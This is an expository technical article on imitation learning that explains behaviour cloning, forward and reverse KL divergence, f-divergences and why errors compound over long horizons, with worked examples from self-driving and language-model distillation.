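# Maximum Likelihood and Distribution-Aware Training in Imitation Learning

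## What it means to imitate a distribution of behaviour

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a skill by copying an expert, which may be a person, another program or a larger model. The program learns from examples of what the expert did instead of from a score for its own performance. Engineers use imitation learning to steer cars, control robots and, on a far larger scale, build language models, which learn to continue a text the way its authors did.

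A problem that occupies much of imitation learning research had already appeared in an early self-driving van. In the late 1980s, Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN, a small neural network that steered the Navlab, a converted Chevrolet van. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1991) describes how the network was trained. A person drove at about four miles per hour for about five minutes, and the network learned to map each camera image, reduced to 30 by 32 pixels, to the driver's steering direction at that moment. It could then steer the van at its top speed of 20 miles per hour, including on stretches of road it had not been trained on.

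A competent driver, however, keeps to the middle of the road, so the recordings contained almost no views from too far left or right, and no examples of steering back from there. Once the network drives, its own small errors produce those views. Pomerleau dealt with this by shifting every image in software, seven times to each side in steps of 0.25 metres, and correcting the steering direction to match, so that each camera frame gave 15 training examples. He had already warned in *ALVINN*, the paper on the first version of the network, that a network learning from a human driver must also see how to recover from a mistake. That version learned from 1,200 simulated images with the road in many different positions.

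The training data come from states the expert visited, but the car will encounter states produced by its own driving. We need some definitions to determine when this difference matters and how training should address it.

### States, policies and trajectories

A *state* $s$ is the situation at one moment, such as the van's position and the road ahead. An *action* $a$ is what the driver does there. A *policy* $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. It is probabilistic because an expert may act differently on two visits to the same state. The *environment* is whatever determines the next state after an action. Running a policy for $H$ steps produces a *trajectory*, or rollout, $\tau=(s_1,a_1,\dots,s_H,a_H)$. The number of steps $H$ is called the *horizon*.

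In the notation of Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, the environment draws the first state from a distribution $P_0$ and each later state from $P_h(s_{h+1}\mid s_h,a_h)$. The probability of a whole trajectory is then a product:

$$\mathbb{P}^{\pi}(\tau)=\underbrace{\prod_{h=1}^{H}\pi_h(a_h\mid s_h)}_{\text{policy}}\;\times\;\underbrace{P_0(s_1)\prod_{h=1}^{H-1}P_h(s_{h+1}\mid s_h,a_h)}_{\text{environment}}$$

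Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log\mathbb{P}^{\pi}(\tau)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log\pi_h(a_h\mid s_h)\;+\;\Big[\log P_0(s_1)+\sum_{h=1}^{H-1}\log P_h(s_{h+1}\mid s_h,a_h)\Big]$$

The environment terms in the bracket do not contain $\pi$, so adjusting the learner does not change them. A training procedure can therefore raise the probability of a recorded trajectory without using them or modelling how vans respond to steering. For the same reason, they cancel when we divide a trajectory's probability under one policy by its probability under another.

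All this holds for a trajectory that already exists. But when the learner drives, the environment terms strongly affect which trajectories occur, because they determine how a slightly wrong steering angle changes the view of the road.

The *occupancy measure* of a policy records how often it visits each state and takes each action there:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Pr{}^{\pi}(s_h=s,\;a_h=a)$$

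*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) defines the occupancy measure $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ as the expected number of times policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$ over an infinite trajectory, with later steps discounted. For any cost $c(s,a)$, the expected discounted total along a trajectory equals $\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a)$, so two policies with the same occupancy measure do equally well on every cost of this form. The occupancy measure discards the order of events, so matching it is a weaker requirement than matching the distribution of whole trajectories.

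### Behaviour cloning, and why language models do it

*Behaviour cloning* is supervised learning of the expert's actions on the states the expert visited. Given $n$ recorded expert trajectories and a class $\Pi$ of policies the learner can represent, its standard form picks

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log\pi_h(a^i_h\mid s^i_h)$$

This is the policy part of the log-probability above, summed over the recordings. Since the environment part does not depend on the policy, the policy that maximises this sum also maximises the probability of the recorded trajectories as a whole. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) likewise observes that fitting the expert's actions one step at a time is maximum likelihood estimation of the expert's entire distribution over trajectories. Training with other losses is often maximum likelihood estimation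 too. For instance, minimising the squared error of a steering angle is maximum likelihood for a policy that adds Gaussian noise of fixed size to its prediction.

A language model fits the definitions with nothing left over. Let the state be the text so far, say "The quick brown fox", and let the action be the next token (a word or piece of a word), here "jumps". The environment's only job is to append the token, and it does so with certainty, so every transition term equals one. The probability of a response $a_1,\dots,a_H$ to a prompt $x$ then reduces to

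$$\mathbb{P}^{\pi}(\tau)=\mu(x)\;\pi_1(a_1\mid x)\;\pi_2(a_2\mid x,a_1)\;\cdots\;\pi_H(a_H\mid x,a_1,\dots,a_{H-1})$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of prompts, over which the model has no influence. Take the logarithm, drop the constant $\log\mu(x)$, sum over the training texts, and the behaviour-cloning objective comes out again. Change its sign and it is the cross-entropy loss of next-token prediction. In pretraining, the expert is everybody who wrote the training text.

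*Supervised fine-tuning* uses the same procedure as pre-training, but on different data. The texts are now responses to prompts, written by humans or a stronger model, and the loss usually covers only the response. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) writes this loss explicitly over pairs of states and actions from a fixed dataset, and *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) calls fine-tuning "no different from pre-training". In practice, the loss can depart slightly from maximum likelihood. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), which covers models that operate websites, divides the loss on each response by its length, so a token in a short response counts more than one in a long response, whereas strict maximum likelihood would weight them equally.

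*Distillation* is imitation in which the expert is a model. The expert is called the teacher and the learner is called the student, and the student is often smaller. Unlike a human driver, a teacher model can give its exact probability for any action in any state, including states that only the student has reached.

### Three things "imitating the expert" can mean

People use the phrase for three achievements, and the differences between them cause a good deal of confusion.

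*Next-action prediction* means guessing what the expert does next in states from the expert's own trajectories. Behaviour cloning optimises this prediction, which is evaluated on held-out recordings.

*Trajectory matching* means that the learner, acting on its own, produces trajectories distributed like the expert's. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) argue in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* that this is the actual goal.

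*Reward matching* means getting as much reward as the expert on the task. If $J(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of a policy $\pi$, the aim is to make the gap $J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)$ between the expert $\pi^*$ and the learned policy $\hat\pi$ small. Foster and colleagues state the goal of imitation this way. The expert need not be the best possible policy, and the learner never observes the reward.

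If a learner's action probabilities equal the expert's in every state the expert can reach, the learner also matches the expert's trajectory distribution and expected reward. Once the learner makes errors, these three kinds of matching are no longer equivalent, but a close match in trajectories still ensures a close match in reward. Rohatgi and colleagues give the exact relation for settings, like text generation, in which the state contains the whole history. Over all reward functions whose total lies between 0 and 1, the largest possible gap in expected reward between expert and learner equals the total variation distance between their trajectory distributions, $\tfrac12\int|d\mathbb{P}^{\hat\pi}-d\mathbb{P}^{\pi^*}|$. Matching trajectories is therefore a good goal when the reward is unknown, though doing well on a particular reward may require far less.

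A small invented example shows how all three differ. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (Kieto, 2026) trains a simulated car that makes 20 decisions a second, so a one-minute drive has a horizon of 1,200 steps. Suppose the expert never leaves the road, and each step that ends on the road earns one point. A careful learner picks the wrong action once in a thousand steps on the road. Each error puts it in a ditch, where it stays because no recording shows a ditch. A sloppy learner errs ten times as often but always steers back onto the road on the next step.

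| | Correct actions on the expert's states | Chance of reproducing the expert's whole drive | Average points out of 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 100% | 100% | 1,200 |
| Careful learner, cannot recover | 99.9% | 30% | 698 |
| Sloppy learner, recovers | 99% | under 0.001% | 1,188 |

The 30% is $0.999^{1200}$, and the 698 is the sum of $0.999^h$ over the 1,200 steps. The careful learner is clearly better on both next-action prediction and trajectory matching, yet it loses more than 40% of the reward, while the sloppy one loses 1%. We can't detect this from the recordings because they contain no ditches, so what a learner does in a ditch has no effect on their likelihood.

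Something similar happens in full-scale driving systems. In *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*, Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) ran a driving model called VaVAM in a simulator reconstructed from real street recordings, and measured how far its planned paths lay from the path a human had driven. Plans from drives that ended in a collision were closer to the human path (a median of 1.2 metres) than plans from completed drives (2.0 metres). This is weak evidence on its own, because the two groups of drives passed through different situations. In a more controlled test, they smoothed the middle of each planned path and left its endpoint alone, which changed the average distance from the human path by about three centimetres. The driving score rose from 23.1 to 39.6 for VaVAM, and from 27.8 to 37.3 for a second model, whose plans had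 moved slightly further from the human path. They attribute the improvement to plans that the car's controller could follow. A model that predicts human driving well can therefore still drive badly for reasons other than unfamiliar states.

Plain cloning does not always fail. Kieto reports a mean steering error of about 0.013 on a scale from −1 to 1, but notes that this figure, measured on expert states, does not show that the car can drive. In Kieto's own runs, the car drove for hours without a collision. Those were informal observations with no other traffic on the road, and the training drives started up to a quarter of a metre off the lane centre, which will have put a few small recoveries into the data.

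### Whose states the learner trains on

*Covariate shift* is a difference between the states seen in training and the states met in use. In most of machine learning it has an external cause, such as a new camera. In imitation learning, the learner's own actions cause it, and the resulting errors can compound as the horizon grows. The same problem arises in simulating road users. *Flow-ERD* (2026) notes that its model trains on logged histories but in use has to continue histories it has generated itself.

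Training is *off-policy* if the trajectories come from a source other than the current learner, such as an expert's recordings, and *on-policy* if the current learner produces them. In on-policy imitation, the expert still supplies the correct actions for the states the learner reaches. ALVINN's shifted images were off-policy data, chosen to resemble what on-policy data would have contained.

For language models, the two kinds of training differ in where the responses come from. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (Zhang, Gai and colleagues, 2026) compares the two objectives. Fine-tuning averages a loss over responses $y\sim\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)$ from the teacher, while on-policy distillation averages the teacher's scores over responses $y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)$ from the student. The usual versions of on-policy distillation also reverse the direction of the Kullback–Leibler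 (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another.

Both kinds are widely used in 2026, often in the same system. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports pretraining on more than 32 trillion tokens of existing text, building specialist models by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and then merging them into one model by on-policy distillation. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes this technique as spreading across language-model training. Off-policy distillation is also still common. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports fine-tuning most of its open models on trajectories from other companies' models. In driving, *CRAFT* (2026) describes training as still largely imitation near expert states, while *OPTED* (2026) starts from a policy cloned from human drivers and then corrects it on the states that policy reaches. *Lao Siji*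 (2026) adapts the driver-assistance system openpilot using both human logs and the system's own simulated drives. It also adds 70,000 human frames re-rendered from up to a metre to the side, much as Pomerleau did in 1991.

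## What maximum likelihood rewards and what it overlooks

Behaviour cloning picks the policy under which the expert's recordings are most probable. This criterion penalises some errors heavily and others hardly at all. We can see which by rewriting the criterion as a divergence between the expert's distribution and the learner's.

### From likelihood to forward KL

Let $p$ be the expert's distribution and $q$ the learner's, either over actions in one state or over whole trajectories. As recordings accumulate, the average log-likelihood of a recording approaches $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[\log q(x)]$, which splits into two parts:

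$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[\log q(x)]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[\log p(x)]}_{-H(p)}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\!\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right]}_{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)}$$

The entropy $H(p)$ measures how varied the expert's behaviour is. It does not depend on the learner, so the learner that maximises expected log-likelihood also minimises $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)$, the *forward KL*. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) also write the supervised fine-tuning loss as forward KL plus a constant entropy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

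The *reverse KL* exchanges the two distributions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right]$$

Forward KL averages over what the expert does, and reverse KL averages over what the learner does. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this the key difference between them.

For trajectories, the environment terms cancel in the ratio, and each divergence becomes a sum over steps:

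$$\mathrm{KL}(\mathbb{P}^{\pi^*}\Vert\,\mathbb{P}^{\pi})=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi^*}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*_h(\cdot\mid s_h)\,\Vert\,\pi_h(\cdot\mid s_h)\big)$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(\mathbb{P}^{\pi}\Vert\,\mathbb{P}^{\pi^*})=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_h(\cdot\mid s_h)\,\Vert\,\pi^*_h(\cdot\mid s_h)\big)$$

Reversing the KL between trajectories therefore changes both the direction of the comparison at each step and the states where it is made. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), who prove the text-generation case in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, recommend choosing the two separately. For example, one can apply forward KL at each step in states the learner has reached.

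The choice of distribution to match also affects how much weight each token gets. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, 2024) shows that matching whole responses by forward KL gives ordinary fine-tuning, which counts every token once. Matching the occupancy measure by forward KL gives early tokens more weight, because the probability of reaching a point in a text includes the probability of every token before it.

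### What each direction costs

Suppose that behaviour falls into two separate regions. The expert is in region A with probability $\alpha$ and the learner with probability $\beta$, and within each region the learner is perfect. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, show that the forward KL is then

$$\alpha\log\frac{\alpha}{\beta}+(1-\alpha)\log\frac{1-\alpha}{1-\beta}$$

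and that exchanging $\alpha$ and $\beta$ gives the reverse KL.

A learner might put 1% of its probability on actions the expert never takes and otherwise match the expert exactly. If region A is everything the expert does, then $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.99$, and the forward KL is $-\ln 0.99$, or about 0.01 nats. Because the forward KL averages over expert behaviour, it reflects only the slightly low probability the learner gives to the expert's actions. It is the same whether the stray 1% goes to turning slightly early or to driving into a wall. The reverse KL is infinite because the learner sometimes takes actions to which the expert gives probability zero.

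Suppose a learner drops half of the expert's behaviour and reproduces the other half exactly, so that $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=1$. The forward KL is infinite, because some recordings are impossible under the learner. The reverse KL is only $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats. Even this penalty arises indirectly, because the learner gives each remaining behaviour twice the expert's probability and every sample therefore contributes $\ln 2$. In general, *CoDMD* (2026) shows that keeping only one component of weight $w$ gives a reverse KL of $-\ln w$. Dropping a habit that the expert shows 1% of the time therefore adds about 0.01 nats of reverse KL, the same as the forward KL penalty for 1% of invented behaviour.

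The infinite KL values require probabilities of exactly zero, which a softmax output layer does not produce. If the expert takes the stray actions once in a million times instead of never, the reverse KL in the 1% example falls to about 0.08 nats. If the learner keeps a millionth of its probability on the missing half, the forward KL in the other example falls to about 6.2 nats. The asymmetry is still large, but anyone distilling one language model into another will see large but finite penalties.

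These penalties explain why likelihood misranked the two simulated drivers on the 1,200-step drive. If the expert has one correct action in each state, the forward KL over the drive is the negative log of the learner's probability of reproducing the drive. It is 1.2 nats for the careful learner that cannot recover and 12 nats for the sloppy one that can. The reverse KL is infinite for both, so using it instead does not fix the ranking. Neither divergence measures how bad a wrong action is.

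### Fitting one normal to two modes

Suppose the expert's action is a single number, drawn from an equal mixture of two normal distributions with means −3 and +3 and variance 1. We might think of an expert who passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half. The learner can only represent a single normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Its expected log-likelihood is

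$$-\tfrac12\log(2\pi\sigma^2)-\frac{\mathbb{E}_p[(x-\mu)^2]}{2\sigma^2}$$

which is largest when $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ equal the mean and variance of the expert's actions. The mean is 0. The variance is 10, of which 1 comes from the spread within each mode and 9 from the distance of each mode from the centre.

| | Expert | Maximum likelihood: mean 0, variance 10 | One mode: mean 3, variance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
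| Probability between −1 and 1 | 2.3% | 25% | 2.3% |
| Probability beyond −6 or 6 | 0.1% | 6% | 0.1% |
| Forward KL from the expert (nats) | 0 | 0.46 | 8.3 |
| Reverse KL from the expert (nats) | 0 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The maximum-likelihood learner steers into the obstacle about a quarter of the time, and its most likely action is to go straight ahead, which the expert almost never does. Yet no other single normal distribution gives the recordings a higher likelihood. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, warned that a model with too little capacity would fail in this way and produce unrealistic images, nonsensical sentences or poor robot behaviour.

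Reverse KL favours a normal distribution that sits on one mode, which gives a divergence very close to $\ln 2$. Ke and colleagues argue for this outcome when demonstrations have several modes, since in many tasks it is enough to imitate any one of them. That argument is reasonable for avoiding obstacles, but it would be a poor one if the goal were to reproduce the expert's variety, as with a model meant to simulate the range of human drivers.

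Reverse KL favors a single mode less strongly than is usually described. With the numbers used here, it has a local minimum at each of the two modes and a third at mean 0 and variance about 7.5, where its value is 0.84 nats. A learner that starts out broad could settle at this third minimum and go on hitting the obstacle. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) also describes a local optimum at each mode, but describes the broad solution as typically a saddle point or a local maximum.

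### When the two directions agree

Both divergences are zero when $q=p$ and positive otherwise, so if the model class contains the expert's policy, that policy minimises both. This result assumes that the divergences are measured against the true expert distribution, which requires unlimited data. With a finite set of recordings, maximum likelihood fits the recordings themselves, and a sufficiently flexible model achieves the highest likelihood by memorising them.

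Forward and reverse KL also nearly agree when the learner is close to the expert. If an expert chooses evenly between two actions and the learner chooses them 51% and 49% of the time, both divergences are 0.0002 nats. If the learner chooses them 90% and 10% of the time, the forward KL is 0.51 and the reverse KL is 0.37. Zucchet and Linderman prove that the two gradients match to first order near the expert, for any fixed distribution of states. They add that the learner's probability for every action must be close to the expert's in relative terms. A small average KL is not enough, since the 1% learner has a tiny forward KL but an infinite reverse KL.

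When the model class does not contain the expert, some error is unavoidable, and minimising each direction of the KL divergence favours the errors that direction penalises least. Zucchet and Linderman show this in a toy language model where one weight matrix has to produce next-token probabilities for many contexts. The student nearly matched the teacher under either divergence when there were few contexts, but the two divergences gave different solutions when there were more contexts than the matrix could fit. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) argues that real distillation usually falls into the second case, because students are much smaller than their teachers, vocabularies are large and optimisation stops short of the global optimum.

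### Where "mode-covering" and "mode-seeking" mislead

Researchers often call forward KL mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking. These labels describe the single-normal example well, but that behavior depends as much on the restriction to a single normal as on the choice of divergence. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with a flexible learner that had a separate probability for each outcome. Minimizing either divergence then recovered the whole target, including all its modes.

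Part of reverse KL also discourages the student from concentrating its probability on a few actions. Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reverse KL as Adaptive Entropy Distillation*, split reverse KL into a term that favours actions to which the teacher gives high probability and a term that favours high entropy in the student. The first term alone would put all the probability on the teacher's top choice. When the two terms have equal weight, as in ordinary reverse KL, a student that can represent any distribution does best by matching the teacher exactly.

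The same confusion affects explanations of why reinforcement learning makes language models less varied. A common method maximises reward minus $\beta$ times the reverse KL from a reference model. This amounts to minimising reverse KL to a target distribution proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(R(y)/\beta)$, where $R(y)$ is the reward for response $y$. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that if two responses are equally likely under the reference model and one has a reward 0.1 higher, that response is about $10^{43}$ times as likely in the target at the commonly used value $\beta=0.001$. A learner that matches this target perfectly will therefore have little variety, even if it is trained with forward KL instead.

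Forward KL is usually expected to preserve existing modes better than reverse KL, but a simulation by Chen and colleagues found the opposite when the learner was a mixture of two normals. Their target had an "old" mode, representing existing skills, and a "new" mode, representing a task to be learned. The learner started on the old mode and trained until its overlap with the new mode had risen by 0.9. With a single normal as the learner, overlap with the old mode fell by 0.64 under forward KL and by 0.70 under reverse KL, in line with the usual expectation. With the mixture, it fell by 0.12 under forward KL, while reverse KL left the old mode largely intact.

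Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove a stronger version for a two-component learner, where forward KL drives the old component's weight to zero and reverse KL recovers the full target. But the two learners also differ in what they are trained to match. The forward-KL learner trains on new data alone, while the reverse-KL learner trains towards a target that includes the old mode. When they mix a fraction $\lambda$ of old samples into the forward-KL data, the old component keeps exactly that weight. The learner therefore loses the old behaviour because the training data lacks it, and maximum likelihood on the full mixture would have kept it.

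Zucchet and Linderman object to using normal distributions as a stand-in for language models at all. For a model with a softmax output layer, trained by forward KL until the loss stops improving, they prove that

$$\text{student entropy}=\text{expert entropy}+\text{remaining forward KL}$$

with each quantity averaged over contexts. The single normal happens to obey the same equation: its entropy is 2.57 nats, the expert's is 2.11, and the difference is the 0.46 in the table. "Covering" thus has an exact meaning here, since whatever the student fails to fit appears as extra spread. In the OLMo 2 language models, they found that average entropy closely matched the training loss after both pretraining and fine-tuning, as the equation requires.

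They found no such rule for reverse KL. In their toy model, it usually made the student less varied than the teacher. When there were too many contexts or the teacher's predictions were too diffuse, it made the student more varied, because the entropy term dominated.

"Mode-seeking" is still partly accurate for flexible models, but the reason is optimisation. *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation* (2025) notes that reverse-KL training can end on a handful of modes even when the model could represent them all. The training signal comes from the learner's own samples, so a mode it rarely samples contributes little. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan describe the same failure in small batches that happen to contain no old behaviour. The labels are therefore a fair guide to what a restricted model will do and to a risk in training a flexible one, but a poor guide to what a flexible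 model would do at its optimum.

### Total variation, Jensen–Shannon and the wider family

Forward and reverse KL belong to a family called *f-divergences*. Given a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$, the divergence is

$$D_f(p\,\Vert\,q)=\sum_x q(x)\,f\!\left(\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right)$$

so each member measures, in its own way, how far the ratio $p/q$ is from one. The function $t\log t$ gives forward KL and $-\log t$ gives reverse KL. Three other members recur in the theory and practice of imitation. In the table, $m$ is the even mixture $\tfrac12(p+q)$, and the last two columns return to the two learners above.

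| Divergence | Formula | 1% on actions the expert never takes | Half of the expert's behaviour dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | $\sum p\log(p/q)$ | 0.010 | infinite |
| Reverse KL | $\sum q\log(q/p)$ | infinite | 0.693 |
| Total variation | $\tfrac12\sum\lvert p-q\rvert$ | 0.010 | 0.500 |
| Squared Hellinger distance | $\sum(\sqrt p-\sqrt q)^2$ | 0.010 | 0.586 |
| Jensen–Shannon | $\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,m)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,m)$ | 0.003 | 0.216 |

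Total variation, squared Hellinger distance and Jensen–Shannon are symmetric and bounded, with maximum values of 1, 2 and $\ln 2$ respectively, so a single impossible action cannot make them infinite. Some distillation methods compromise between forward and reverse KL by using a weighted form of Jensen–Shannon that ranges from one to the other.

Total variation has the most direct meaning for imitation, since it is Rohatgi and colleagues' worst-case gap in expected reward. In the two-mode example, it is about 0.41 for the maximum-likelihood learner and 0.50 for the one-mode learner. The maximum-likelihood learner therefore has the smaller worst case if we know nothing about the reward, but the one-mode learner is clearly better if we know that the reward is for missing the obstacle. Which error is preferable depends on the task, so we can't determine it from a divergence between the two distributions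 alone.

Pinsker's inequality connects total variation to KL in either direction:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)}$$

*TMPO* (2026) uses it to limit how far a learner can under-represent any trajectory. A forward KL close to zero over whole trajectories therefore guarantees that the learner imitates well, including in the rewards it earns. The guarantee is loose, though. For the 1% learner, it allows a total variation of up to 0.07, while the true value is 0.01.

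### What each objective requires

The choice between forward and reverse KL often depends on what information is available. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) explains that forward KL can be used whenever we can sample from the target. Reverse KL requires evaluating the target's density, at least up to a constant factor. Human drivers and writers provide only samples, so pretraining on their data has to use forward KL. A teacher model also provides probabilities, so reverse KL is possible too.

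| Objective | Needed from the expert | Needed from the learner |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL over trajectories (maximum likelihood) | Recorded trajectories | Its probability for each recorded action |
| Forward KL at each step, in the learner's states | Actions or probabilities in states the learner reaches | Rollouts, and its probability for each expert action |
| Reverse KL over trajectories | Probabilities for the learner's actions, in states the learner reaches | Rollouts, and its own action probabilities |
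| Jensen–Shannon and other f-divergences, from samples alone | Recorded trajectories | Rollouts, and a learned estimate of the ratio $p/q$ |

The ratio in the last row can be estimated without the missing probabilities. A classifier trained to distinguish expert samples from learner samples implicitly estimates $p/q$, and *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) explains how this makes any f-divergence usable, including reverse KL. This approach requires a second model, whose errors feed into the learner's training.

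Maximum likelihood is the only objective in the table that can be optimized from recordings alone, without running the learner. For a language model, running the learner takes computing time. For a car or robot, it means letting an imperfect policy act, at least in a simulator, and in the second row it also requires an expert to say what the policy should have done.

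## How errors compound, and how expert corrections limit them

In the 1,200-step example, the careful driver chose wrongly only once in a thousand steps on the road, yet it lost 502 of its 1,200 points. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that a learner that is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$ per step on the expert's states can lose at most on the order of $H^2\varepsilon$ over $H$ steps. If each mistake affected only its own step, the loss would be about $H\varepsilon$.

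### Where the quadratic term comes from

Suppose each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and the expert always takes the same action in a given state. Let $C(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of a policy $\pi$. Let $\varepsilon_h$ be the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's at step $h$, in a state drawn from the expert's trajectories. The error rate $\varepsilon$ is the average of $\varepsilon_h$ over the $H$ steps.

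Until its first mistake, the learner has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is in a state the expert could also have reached. The probability that the first mistake comes at step $h$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_h$. The recordings don't cover what happens next, so we assume the worst: the learner pays 1 on that step and on every later one, while the expert would have paid nothing. A first mistake at step $h$ then costs at most $H-h+1$, which is never more than $H$:

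$$C(\hat\pi)-C(\pi^*)\;\le\;\sum_{h=1}^{H}\varepsilon_h\,(H-h+1)\;\le\;H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\varepsilon_h\;=\;H^2\varepsilon$$

One factor of $H$ is the number of opportunities to make a mistake, and the other is the number of steps over which a mistake can keep hurting performance.

If $\varepsilon=0.001$ at every step and the worst case happens, the learner has made a mistake by step $h$ with probability $1-(1-\varepsilon)^h$, and its expected cost is the sum of these probabilities over all steps.

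| Horizon | Each mistake costs only its own step | First mistake costs every later step too | Bound $H^2\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 1,200 | 1.2 | 502 | 1,440 |

Doubling the horizon from 100 to 200 nearly quadruples the loss. In the last row, which is the careful driver, the bound exceeds the total number of points, so it is no longer informative. The loss also grows more slowly there because most runs already contain a mistake.

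In the first two rows the loss is about half the bound, because a mistake near the end affects few remaining steps. The loss reaches the full bound only if the mistakes come at the start. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quotes an example in which the learner's total cost is $(1-\varepsilon H)\,C(\pi^*)+H^2\varepsilon$. A learner has this expected cost if, with probability $\varepsilon H$, it goes wrong on the first step and incurs a cost of 1 on every step.

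Errors can compound even in very small decision problems. In Cliff, an example from *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021), one wrong action can drop the learner into a state it can never leave. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) shows that the loss can still be of order $H^2\varepsilon$ when the learner could recover in one step. Its example has a good state, where the expert always takes action 1 and incurs no loss, and a bad state, where each step adds a loss of 1 and action 2 leads straight back to the good state. The expert never enters the bad state, so the demonstrations don't show how to leave it, and a cloned policy that slips into it may repeat action 1 until time runs out.

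Sequence prediction can behave in the same way. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. With the correct previous item as input, it errs with probability $\varepsilon$. With its own previous output as input, it makes

$$\frac H2-\frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{H+1}}{4\varepsilon}+\frac12$$

mistakes on average. For $\varepsilon=0.001$ that is 4.7 mistakes in 100 items and 17.7 in 200. The formula describes a process in which a second slip cancels the first, so quadratic growth doesn't require mistakes to be permanent.

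These examples show how a learner with a given error rate might perform, rather than how a sensible learner will perform with a given amount of data. In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) point out that behaviour cloning loses nothing on Ross and Bagnell's own example once it has seen a single expert trajectory. They then construct a harder family of problems with $|\mathcal S|$ states. Given $N$ expert trajectories, every method loses at least on the order of $|\mathcal S|H^2/N$ on some member of this family, even if it can query the expert while it acts. In a state that never came up in training, the learner knows neither what the expert would do nor where each action leads. Cloning a deterministic expert already achieves this rate, so interaction with the expert does not improve the rate in the worst case. But the worst case is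 not the usual one. Foster and colleagues showed that log-loss training can avoid the quadratic penalty under suitable conditions, and corrections can help a great deal when the expert can undo the learner's mistakes.

### Recoverability

*Recoverability*, written $\mu$, is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Let $Q^*_h(s,a)$ be the expected cost from step $h$ onwards if the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the expert does everything after that. Then $\mu$ is the smallest number for which

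$$Q^*_h(s,a)-Q^*_h(s,\pi^*(s))\le\mu$$

for every step, state and action. Swamy and colleagues describe it as roughly the number of steps the expert needs to recover from an arbitrary mistake.

Ross and colleagues use this quantity to replace $H^2$ with $\mu H$, but they have to measure the error rate somewhere else. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{own}}$ be the learner's average rate of disagreement with the expert in the states the learner itself visits. Then

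$$C(\hat\pi)\;\le\;C(\pi^*)+\mu H\varepsilon_{\text{own}}$$

The proof compares a series of hybrid policies in which the learner acts for the first $h$ steps and the expert acts for the rest, so $h=0$ gives the expert and $h=H$ gives the learner. Each hybrid differs from the previous one at a single step, where the learner acts instead of the expert. The learner has reached the state at that step by itself, and the expert takes over afterward. The change adds at most $\mu$ to the cost if the learner's action differs from the expert's, and nothing if the actions agree. Summing over the $H$ changes gives the bound.

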